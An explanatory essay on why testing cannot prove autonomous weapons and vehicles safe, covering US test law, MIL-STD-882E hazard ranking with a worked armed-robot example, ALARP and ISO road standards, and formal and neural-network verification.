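# Reasonable confidence instead of proof: testing autonomous weapons and vehicles

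## Why can testing not prove that an autonomous system will never cause an unacceptable outcome?

Buyers of a weapon or vehicle use test and evaluation, a body of trials, measurements and analysis, to learn what it does and to show others that it is fit for use. Most of these methods were developed for machines that a person operates, but autonomous systems choose their own actions. Some are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Whoever approves such a machine wants to know that it can do its job and that it will not attack civilians, fire on friendly troops or run over a pedestrian. Trials are a good way to show that it can do its job, but they are a poor way to establish that it will never cause any of these outcomes.

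In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) use two soldiers to illustrate the difference between showing that someone can do something and showing that he will never do something else. (Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government.) A marksman who claims he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres can prove it by hitting one. To measure how reliably he hits it, he can fire many rounds while someone counts the hits. But nobody tries to show that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian, by accident or on purpose. Convincing evidence of this may well be needed for an autonomous system.

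One example can prove that something can happen. To prove that it never will, a tester has to run every case, or run some cases and have a sound reason for inferring the rest. Testers can often do one or the other for simple machines, but they can do neither for most ambitious autonomous systems.

### How a US defence program tests a weapon

A program office is the government team that manages a system's development and purchase, from design to delivery. Engineers and government testers run developmental tests to find out how the system behaves, work out why it misbehaves, and certify that it has reached an interim goal. In later operational tests, ordinary troops use the system in realistic missions, and testers judge whether it is effective and suitable.

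Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the program office, must also have reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon effective and suitable. The report does not have to be favourable. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as operational testing. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, an online guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, each military service's own test agency runs the trials, and the decision on full-rate production or full deployment follows.

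The Pentagon has reduced its oversight of weapons testing. An order of May 2025 cut the Director's office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to the government audit covered in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Pentagon now wants to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems it buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

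Operational testing uses only a handful of missions because developmental testing is presumed to have already established how the system performs over its whole intended range of conditions. Tate and Sparrow give the example of fighter aircraft, which testers usually fly one against one, two against two and two against four. If developmental testing cannot cover the full range, there is no basis for relying on so few missions. Tate and Sparrow also say that nobody yet knows how to choose an equivalent set of missions for a highly autonomous system.

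### From training people to designing machines

An autonomous system does much of what the operator used to do. It perceives by collecting sensor data and building a model of its surroundings. It reasons from that model about things it cannot directly sense, such as what another vehicle is about to do. Then it works out the available actions and selects one. A soldier who glimpses a figure through dust and holds fire goes through the same steps in a second, and the army relies on training to make such decisions tolerable.

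Conventional safety certificates reflect that reliance. A rifle's certificate covers whether the weapon might explode in the user's face, burn the user's hands or send a bullet somewhere other than where it points. It does not cover the risk that someone will aim the rifle at friendly forces, or steal it and use it on civilians. Armies deal with those risks by screening and training people. Tate and Sparrow call a requirement that a system must not do something a negative requirement, and they argue that autonomy means many of these must be met through the system's design instead of through screening and training. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, add that testers have also relied on the operator's common sense to keep the test range safe.

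The Pentagon has since adopted much the same view. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives government test teams non-binding methods and advice, mainly for the developmental stage. It covers military systems that act physically and independently, but not business software, decision aids that only advise a person, or commercial products with no military purpose. The department lists the shift of responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester among the main difficulties.

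Another reason nobody can simply apply armies' tolerance of human soldiers to machines is that machines with the same design and training are likely to share their failures. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) points this out, and adds that such machines may fail simultaneously across a whole force. Soldiers differ, so one soldier's lapse is little evidence of how the next will behave.

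### Counting the cases

A system's state space is the set of all combinations of conditions it can meet and internal states it can be in. If the space is small, testers can test every combination and reach very high confidence. Some autonomous functions are this simple. An anti-lock brake, for example, decides whether to pump by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues see no new testing problem there.

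The trouble comes from multiplication. Suppose that 20 factors matter and that each can take just four levels. The number of combinations is

$$4^{20} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776,$$

or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, day and night, the program would need some 35,000 years. A twenty-first factor makes it about 139,000. Nor is 20 a large number. The Department of Defense names ten weather-related factors alone, from humidity to sun angle, before it gets to terrain, bystanders, friendly units and whatever the enemy decides to do. Its own estimate for the conditions and scenarios that a system may encounter is billions to trillions of combinations.

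One could object that a trillion is no longer frightening. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand cases a second, would finish the list in under two weeks. This is a fair point about the arithmetic, but the figure of 1.1 trillion is far too kind. Four levels is a coarse grid, and a machine that behaves well at 10 and 20 degrees may still do something odd at 15. Conditions also change during a mission while the machine carries its memory forward; Sparrow and colleagues count memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions as part of the space. If a mission has only ten moments, and any of the 1.1 trillion combinations can occur at each, the number of possible sequences is $4^{200}$, or roughly $10^{120}$. No computer will run those. (Whether a pass in simulation says much about the real world is a separate worry.)

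A random sample of test situations represents future use only if the tester knows how often each situation will come up. Sparrow and colleagues think that for autonomous systems those frequencies are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. An adversary makes the problem worse, because it has a strong incentive to look for conditions that the sample missed.

### Why a well-chosen sample does not fill the gaps

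Statisticians have a better tool than random sampling, called design of experiments, in which they carefully choose a small number of test points and infer performance everywhere else. Tate and Sparrow explain it with a car tyre. Manufacturers cannot, and need not, test a tyre on every mix of surface, temperature, water and bend.

A little algebra shows how large the saving is. Suppose that braking distance $y$ depends on 20 numerical factors $x_1, \dots, x_{20}$ through a smooth curved surface of the usual kind:

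$$y = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i b_{ii} x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j$$

That equation has 1 + 20 + 20 + 190 = 231 unknown coefficients. In principle, 231 well-placed tests are enough to estimate them, plus some repeats to measure the noise. The tester can then use the equation to predict the result for any of the trillion combinations. So few tests are enough only if the real surface resembles the equation in the places where nobody tested, an assumption that physics supports for tyres.

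Tate and Sparrow list four conditions that have to hold before the method solves the problem, and they expect that autonomous systems will generally not meet them all:

- Testers must know which parameters matter. With a learned component they often do not. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision system that seems to recognise stop signs but may in fact stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. A tester who varied distance, angle and lighting might never think to vary the colour of a passing van.
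- There must not be too many important parameters. The weather list above uses up half of a 20-factor budget, and each friendly unit or bystander brings more.
- Performance must change smoothly between the test points. Autonomous decision-making can respond in highly nonlinear ways, and small, clever changes to an input can deceive a machine-learning component altogether.
- Testers must know in advance where performance changes sharply. A tyre engineer knows to look hard at the freezing point of water. Nobody has an equivalent map for a trained network, and finding the cliffs was much of the reason for testing in the first place.

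Even where the conditions roughly hold, a fitted surface mainly describes typical performance. A fatal error may occur in a tiny region of the state space between tested points where the machine did well, and the fitted surface will not show it.

Design of experiments is still useful because live trials are expensive and it gets more information out of each one. The Pentagon is right to still recommend it, as part of a family of scientific test techniques that its regulations require. But a program can no longer treat good results at the chosen test points as proof that the system will do well everywhere else.

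### Learned components and emergent behaviour

When sampling a system's behavior is not enough, testers can check conventional software by following the program's steps and logic, but a neural network has no such steps to follow. Tate and Sparrow call its outputs "hunches", which training makes more accurate but not explainable. An engineer who traces the computation finds a very large number of weighted sums but no recognizable reason for the output.

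Learned components can also defeat a standard safety technique. Engineers normally start from the worst outcome, identify the system state that would produce it, and work backwards to the circumstances that could lead there. This can fail when the chain includes a neural network, because there is no general way to work out which inputs would lead the network to a given output. Ordinary fault-finding becomes harder too. Tate and Sparrow imagine a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a certain threat. From the outside, they could not tell whether the sensors missed the threat, the perception software misidentified it, or the system rated it unimportant or decided not to report it.

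Testing can also miss emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts. For example, no driver intends traffic gridlock, and studying one driver will not reveal it. Speakers on a satellite link keep talking and pausing at the same moments because normal conversational habits combine badly with the signal delay. Tate and Sparrow think autonomous systems that interact with people and with one another are even more prone to emergent behaviour. Testing each component separately will not rule it out, and Sparrow and colleagues know of no general theory that would predict which inputs trigger it, or how large, and therefore how easy to find, the regions of dangerous inputs are.

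All these difficulties stem from the lack of a theory that can predict a finished autonomous system's behaviour from its algorithm and training data. Developers therefore have to build, try and adjust. A bridge designer, by contrast, knows before construction how much load the bridge will carry, and knows what it will not do as well as what it will, so testing only has to confirm that the builders followed the design. Haugh and colleagues note that if an autonomous system goes on learning after delivery, testers would also have to predict what it might become.

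### What the Pentagon still lists as unsolved

Seven years after Tate and Sparrow's paper, test teams had many more methods. The 2025 guidebook describes 29, including simulation, adversarial testing and run-time monitors that override the autonomous part when it is about to do something unsafe. But the underlying problem it describes was already familiar in 2018.

The Department of Defense writes that directly evaluating a machine-learning algorithm can be impossible, because the patterns it uses depend on its training data as well as its design. Its performance cannot be guaranteed, since the data are finite and the future is uncertain. Representative data are hard to get, especially for combat against a foreign opponent. Large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse fully even when it contains no machine learning, so returning to hand-written rules would not remove the difficulty.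 The risks the department lists include unknown performance in untested situations and unpredictable behaviour in new ones.

On test coverage, the department again notes that a learned component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its output, in which case testers have to characterise the whole system by trial. It recommends starting with small experiments on single components and building up, but warns that no single method produces enough evidence. It also does not claim that all its methods together guarantee success.

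Mathematical proof can settle some narrow questions about software, and testers learn far more from a determined search for failures, which Tate and Sparrow recommend in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, than from an easy demonstration. But neither can guarantee that a system will never cause an unacceptable outcome. The armed forces already field explosives without such a guarantee, relying on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Sparrow and colleagues say no feasible number of trials could confirm those figures. Tate and Sparrow write that, in practice, a program for an autonomous system must similarly provide "reasonable confidence" rather than "proof that unacceptable outcomes will not occur", though they warn that the usual five-by-five risk matrix will not provide that confidence.

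## What does "reasonable confidence" ask a program to show?

Tate and Sparrow do not put a number on "reasonable confidence". For others to be able to check whether a program has reached it, the program has to state an upper limit on the failure rate, a confidence level for that limit, and the operating conditions in which it holds. The failure rate is the probability of an unacceptable outcome per trial, mission, hour or mile. For example, a program might claim with 95% confidence that an armed robot will wrongly attack someone on fewer than 1 in 10,000 daytime patrols in open country.

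### Two programs with the same failure rate

Suppose two programs each report one failure per 1,000 missions. Program A had one failure in 1,000 missions, and Program B had 100 in 100,000. If the missions were independent and resembled future use, Program A can claim with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 210, while Program B can claim that its rate is below about 1 in 850.

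The gap is starker if someone else sets the limit. Say the limit is 1 in 500. If Program A's true rate were exactly that bad, it would still have had a 41% chance of seeing one failure or none, so its evidence supports the limit with only 59% confidence. Program B's evidence supports it with more than 99.99%. (A confidence level of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the machine is safe. It means that a machine at or beyond the limit would produce results this good at most 5% of the time.)

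The operating conditions matter just as much. A robot might wrongly attack someone on 1 in 10,000 missions in clear air and 1 in 100 in dust. If 1% of the test missions are dusty, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000. In a place where half the missions are dusty, the same robot's rate would be about 1 in 200.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given distribution, so a system's accuracy depends on that distribution. The paper also describes validating a system's stated operating conditions as very hard and an open research question. Carmakers have the same difficulty with a driverless car's operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and speeds for which they approve it.

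### Why the usual risk matrix does not fit

American program offices normally manage risk with a 5-by-5 matrix. The manager lists what could go wrong, scores each item from one to five for likelihood and from one to five for consequence, and plots it on the grid. Items that score high on both get money and attention first. This is a sensible way to manage the risk that a supplier will deliver late.

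Tate and Sparrow object that the matrix focuses on identified risks that are serious and reasonably likely, with a probability of around 5%. For a complex autonomous system, they say, the program needs evidence that unidentified risks, some of them possibly catastrophic, are extremely rare, with "multiple zeros in the probability".

So the matrix has the wrong scale, and it also needs a list. The scale is the easier problem, since a program could simply add rows for rarer events. The list is harder. If the ways of failing are rare and do not overlap, the total failure rate is

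$$p = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n + p_u$$

where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the rates for the $n$ risks that somebody has identified and $p_u$ is the combined rate for everything that nobody has thought of. Engineers can estimate and reduce each identified risk. They cannot score $p_u$ on a grid, because there is no event to describe and no cause to remove.

Testers can still gather evidence about $p_u$. If they run the whole system and count every unacceptable outcome, whatever its cause, they get an upper limit on $p$. That limit also applies to $p_u$, which cannot be larger than $p$, but it holds only for conditions like those in the trials. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends that testers obtain and check a model of how the system makes its decisions before they draw conclusions about other conditions.

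Some programs may not recognise that they have this kind of risk. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programs whether they involved AI, none replied, although by the center's own count several hundred did. Budgets or politics may explain part of the lack of replies, but a risk process that relies on programs to report their own problems seems unreliable.

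### How MIL-STD-882E ranks a hazard

American programs use a stricter method for safety than for cost and schedule. It comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, such as an unintended death, injury or loss of equipment. The program identifies hazards, records them in a tracking system, assesses the risk of each, reduces it, checks that the reduction worked, and gets an official to accept the remaining risk.

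There are four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disability and injuries that put three or more people in hospital. Marginal ones cost someone at least a day's work, and negligible ones do not. The program combines the severity with a probability level and reads off the risk:

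| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

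A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that are no longer present. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to this level. A hazard that could kill someone therefore stays at medium risk or above unless the designers remove it.

The numbers in the table are only an example from an appendix. The mandatory definitions are in words. "Remote", for example, means "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". According to a briefing from the NDIA, a defence industry association, the 2012 revision took the numbers out of the main text. A program may still use numbers if it documents how it defines them, and the department generally prefers them when representative data exist.

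The table answers half of Tate and Sparrow's complaint about the 5-by-5 matrix, because the table's lowest level is below one in a million. It does not address the other half, which is that a hazard has to be on the list before anyone can rank it.

### Software and the people who sign

The Department of Defense accepts that probability works badly for software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the history of similar valves, but most software is written for one application and has no such history. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has, in five categories:

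1. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can detect a problem and step in to prevent the mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous software also has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. Displays that demand an immediate, predetermined action from the operator belong here too.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that a separate controller has to complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition.
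4. Influential software only informs an operator, who does not need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. The last category is for software with no safety impact.

The control category and the severity determine the level of rigour, which is how much analysis and testing the program must do. At the top level, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. The second level omits the code analysis, and the third also omits the design analysis. If a program does not finish the top-level work, it has to record a high risk. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk.

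Acceptance has to come before the program exposes people to the hazard. In a briefing from the NDIA (2005) on the previous edition of the standard, medium risks go to the program manager, serious ones to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high ones to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service. For the navy, that last official was an assistant secretary, according to the Department of the Navy (2007). The Department of the Air Force (2023) still used the top two ranks when it ordered one of its centres to keep a database of high and serious risks that they had accepted. A representative of the future users, of equal rank to the person accepting the risk, must also agree to every serious or high one. (Other reviewers have a say over a weapon as well, but they do not own the risk in this sense.)

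The 2012 edition of the standard remains in force, with one set of changes from September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) traces the changes to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. The standard now defines civilian harm and gives civilian-harm requirements as an example of what a program must identify and write into its specifications. The plan mentions features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. Hales lists no changes to the severity and probability tables.

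A bigger revision has been slow to arrive. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was still deciding whether to revise it, cancel it or replace parts of it. A new edition, 882F, was only a possibility. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the 2023 version as the most current, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing 882E in May.

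### Taking an armed robot through the tables

An engineer working on an armed ground robot that patrols a perimeter and can fire without human approval might worry that its vision software will mistake a farmer carrying a long tool for a fighter carrying a rifle. She has good reason to list this risk, because the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a companion to the standard, includes firing on unintended targets among its five example mishaps and erroneous target discrimination among the possible causes.

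The severity is easy. Someone could die, so the hazard is catastrophic.

The probability is not. Suppose the program estimates one wrongful attack per 2,000 missions and uses the example ranges. Per mission, that is 0.0005, which falls in the remote band, so the risk is serious and the program executive officer can accept it. But the standard also lets a program measure probability over the life of one item. If each robot does 300 missions a year for five years, the chance that it wrongly attacks someone at least once is

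$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1500} \approx 0.53.$$

That is far into the frequent band, so the risk is now high and the decision moves up to the service's top buying official. The robot and the estimate are the same, and only the denominator has changed.

The remote band is also very wide. An army with 200 of these robots would run 60,000 missions a year. At one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions, it would have about 60 a year, and at one per million, about one every 17 years. Both rates are labeled remote if the program counts per mission. The department tells programs to define the size of the fleet, and 60 deaths a year would hardly fit its description of a remote mishap for the whole fleet ("unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur"). A reviewer should ask for the expected number of mishaps across the fleet as well as the label.

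If nothing can catch the mistake before the robot fires, the software's vision and firing functions are in the autonomous category and need the highest level of rigour. Adding an independent safety mechanism that has time to intervene makes them semi-autonomous, but the level of rigour stays the same because the hazard is fatal. The level drops only if a separate controller has to complete the command to fire. If that controller is a person, the robot is no longer an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

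An appendix gives a way to rate any remaining software defect. A defect that can lead directly to a death is a high risk. If one independent interlock or human action could still prevent the death, the risk is serious; with two it is medium, and with three it is low. The count is useful only if the interlocks would work against the particular error. For example, a map of no-fire zones is independent of the camera, but it would not protect a farmer standing in a zone where firing is permitted.

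The designers then try to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks their options. The best option is to remove the hazard, perhaps by letting the robot fire only at vehicles above a certain size. Changing the design to make the error rarer comes second, followed by protective devices, warnings, and finally training and procedures. For a catastrophic hazard, a program should avoid relying on training and procedures alone. Although the farmer has had no training, this fits the broader shift from training people to designing machines.

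### The hazard that nobody listed

Suppose the same robot has another flaw. When several people huddle under a plastic sheet in the rain, the software mistakes them for a vehicle and the robot fires. The rule about vehicles, which the designers added to protect the farmer, has made this flaw worse. Nobody has thought of the flaw, so it has no entry in the tracking system, no severity category and no probability level, and no official has accepted its risk. The program can complete every step for every hazard on its list and still send the robot out with this flaw.

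Under the standard, officials accept the risks of "known system-related hazards". The department expects programs to search for hazards systematically, using accident records and experience with similar systems, and to return for a new decision if a new hazard appears after delivery. But a new kind of autonomous weapon may have few accident records to learn from, and a mishap report can reveal a hazard only after the mishap has happened.

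The software rules offer some protection here. Engineers apply the level of rigour to a whole software function, so someone who reviews the design of the vision system and tests it hard may come across the plastic sheet by accident.

But the work produces no estimate of $p_u$. An official cannot tell from even a perfect record of completed tasks whether the remaining surprises will occur once in a thousand missions or once in ten million.

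Learning makes the list even harder to complete. The Department of Defense warns that as machines learn, they may create new internal states and even new modes of operation, which undermines the standard analysis. Its guide therefore bars a machine from acting on newly learned behaviour until someone has validated it. The department also calls its own list of example mishaps incomplete. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun adapting its methods to software that contains AI, including by collecting safety data.

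### Other wordings in Britain and on the road

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

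MIL-STD-882E has a weaker rule. A program should reduce a risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and safety gets no extra weight against those constraints. Suppose that a second sensor would add 2% to the robot's price and halve the number of misidentifications. Under the British test, a maker would struggle to justify leaving it out, even if the robot already met its limit. An American program manager could more easily justify leaving it out on budget grounds.

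Carmakers aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's prevailing moral standards. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car will be in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the development work must be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes also using these rules in military programs, because the American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives little detail on which precautions each level of risk requires.

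ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A driverless car can also kill someone when every part works as designed, for example because the camera cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers these cases. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and developers have to find evidence that the unknown hazardous ones are rare enough. Of these standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to what Tate and Sparrow want, though developers must still choose and defend the threshold themselves.

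### Is "reasonable" too vague to bind anyone?

MIL-STD-882E itself offers a sceptic plenty of support. It defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, which is circular. Programs can also get approval to use their own versions of the tables, and, as in the robot example, changing the denominator can lower a risk's rating from high to serious.

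Yet vague words can bind people if someone has to justify how they applied them. In a British prosecution under the 1974 Act, the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The American system has no equivalent burden, but it does require records. The program has to write down its numerical definitions, its estimate for each hazard and the precautions it chose, and an official has to accept the risk for a particular configuration of the machine. The government keeps those records for the life of the system. If the robot's makers estimated one wrongful attack in 2,000 missions and it commits five in the first 500, anyone with access to the file can see that the estimate was wrong and who relied on it.

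The Pentagon evidently cares about these obligations. Its working group considered 31 outside standards as replacements for MIL-STD-882E and found only one worth a full evaluation. Hales reports that the group rejected that one too, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix, did not require approval before exposing people to hazards, and was not contractually binding.

The reply to the sceptic is fairly strong for listed hazards. Numbers, names and written reasons let an outsider check whether a program kept to the limit it chose, though they do not guarantee that the limit is strict. The reply fails for unlisted hazards, because there is no entry to check and nobody has signed for one. A program could largely fix this by stating a limit on the total rate of unacceptable outcomes from any cause, with a confidence level and operating conditions, and having a named official accept it.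 The mandatory part of MIL-STD-882E does not require this.

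## What can still be proved about an autonomous system?

If a program can prove that an event will never happen, which engineers call formal verification, it does not have to estimate how often the event happens. Much research money went into formal verification after Intel sold Pentium processors that made division errors, and Microsoft built a verifier into its kit for writing device drivers. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* that it is the only robust way to analyse the decisions of future autonomous systems, because a proof covers all of a machine's possible states and testing covers only a sample.

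### Keeping a truck inside a boundary

Suppose a robot truck must never leave a permitted area. An engineer starts with a mathematical model of the truck, in which it drives straight at the boundary, $d$ metres away, at speed $v$. The driving software may choose any acceleration up to $a$ = 2 m/s². A simple controller checks the truck every $T$ = 0.5 seconds and can take over and brake at $b$ = 4 m/s².

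Next she states the property in logic:

$$\Box\,(d \ge 0)$$

The box means "at every moment of every possible run". She then looks for a proof of the property or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it.

Her first rule is to brake once the truck is within 15 metres of the boundary. This rule can fail even though a truck at 10 m/s can stop in 12.5 metres. Suppose the controller checks when the truck is 15.1 metres away, and the software then accelerates. Half a second later the truck has 9.85 metres left and is moving at 11 m/s, so it needs 15.1 metres to stop. It crosses the boundary by more than five metres.

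So she changes the rule. The software may keep control until the next check only if

$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

The right-hand side is the distance the truck covers in the worst possible half-second plus the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 m/s, this is 20.4 metres.

In the proof, the truck counts as safe if it can still stop before the boundary, meaning $d \ge v^2/2b$. If the rule leaves the software in control, the truck will still be safe at the next check, whatever the software does. If the controller takes over, braking uses up distance no faster than it shortens the stopping distance, so the truck stays safe. A truck that starts safe therefore stays safe and never crosses the boundary.

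This proof covers every speed, distance and sequence of decisions, which no test program could do. For larger systems, engineers use software to find the proof. A model checker searches all the states of a finite model, while a theorem prover helps a person build a proof like the one above. The Department of Defense recommends both but warns that they need expensive specialists, become costly to run on very large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

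### Proofs about neural networks

Nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning, but a trained network is still a fixed mathematical function $f$, and a verifier can calculate what it does over a whole range of inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X},\quad \psi(f(x))$$

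In words, the output has the property $\psi$ for every input $x$ in the set $\mathcal{X}$.

Most verifiers work by calculating bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds them. The answer is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. A crude method that tracks each range separately gets −4 to 4, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does. Better methods track how the numbers depend on each other. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this method, called branch and bound, as the state of the art. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the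 size of the network.

The best-known early success in verifying an autonomous system involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers wanted to replace its two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that these simulations could not rule out bad advice at points between those tested.

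The researchers checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. There had already been signs of this error in simulations, and retraining was meant to fix it.

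These results were impressive but had two gaps. The verifier used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that its proofs were sound. And although they had proved facts about the advice, they had not proved that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Today's tools prove many of the ACAS Xu cases in about two seconds each, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on five sets of cases show how much depends on the kind of network:

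| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

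Size alone clearly doesn't determine how hard a network is to check. The largest network was easy partly because some of its cases let only a few pixels change. The transformers (the design behind today's language models) are tiny, but their mathematics is harder to bound. The trouble with the traffic signs comes mostly from the networks themselves, since the tool found small changes to the picture that altered the answer in 36 of the 45 cases.

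Most of the image cases concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and tries to prove that the label stays the same. This proof often fails even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One such network labels 84% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66% of them.

Language models are even harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certifying the next word from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, for 40% of 50 samples, within a very small range of inputs. These certificates are weaker than proofs because the method relies on a safety factor set high enough that the researchers saw no false certificates.

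Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. ACT, another tool, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the people who set those cases had removed the ones with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, and an outside reviewer would be wise to ask for the same.

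### Guarding a component that nobody can verify

The proof about the truck assumed nothing about the driving software except a limit on acceleration. The truck would stay inside the boundary even if the software were a neural network with a billion weights or chose its actions at random.

Run-time assurance pairs the autonomous part of a machine with a simple monitor and a backup controller. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the autonomous part did the worst thing possible until the next check. If not, the backup takes over.

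The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe.
- The limits in the model are true of the real machine. The truck's brakes, for example, must really deliver 4 m/s².
- The monitor checks on time, and $T$ includes any delay in switching.
- The monitor's measurements are right, or wrong by no more than a margin that the rule allows for.
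- The monitor, the switch and the backup all work, and the autonomous part cannot disable them.
- The backup has somewhere safe to go. A truck can stop, but an aeroplane needs something like a holding pattern.

Tate and colleagues stress that the monitor and the switching logic need verifying too. Verifying them is much easier than verifying the autonomous part if both are short pieces of ordinary code.

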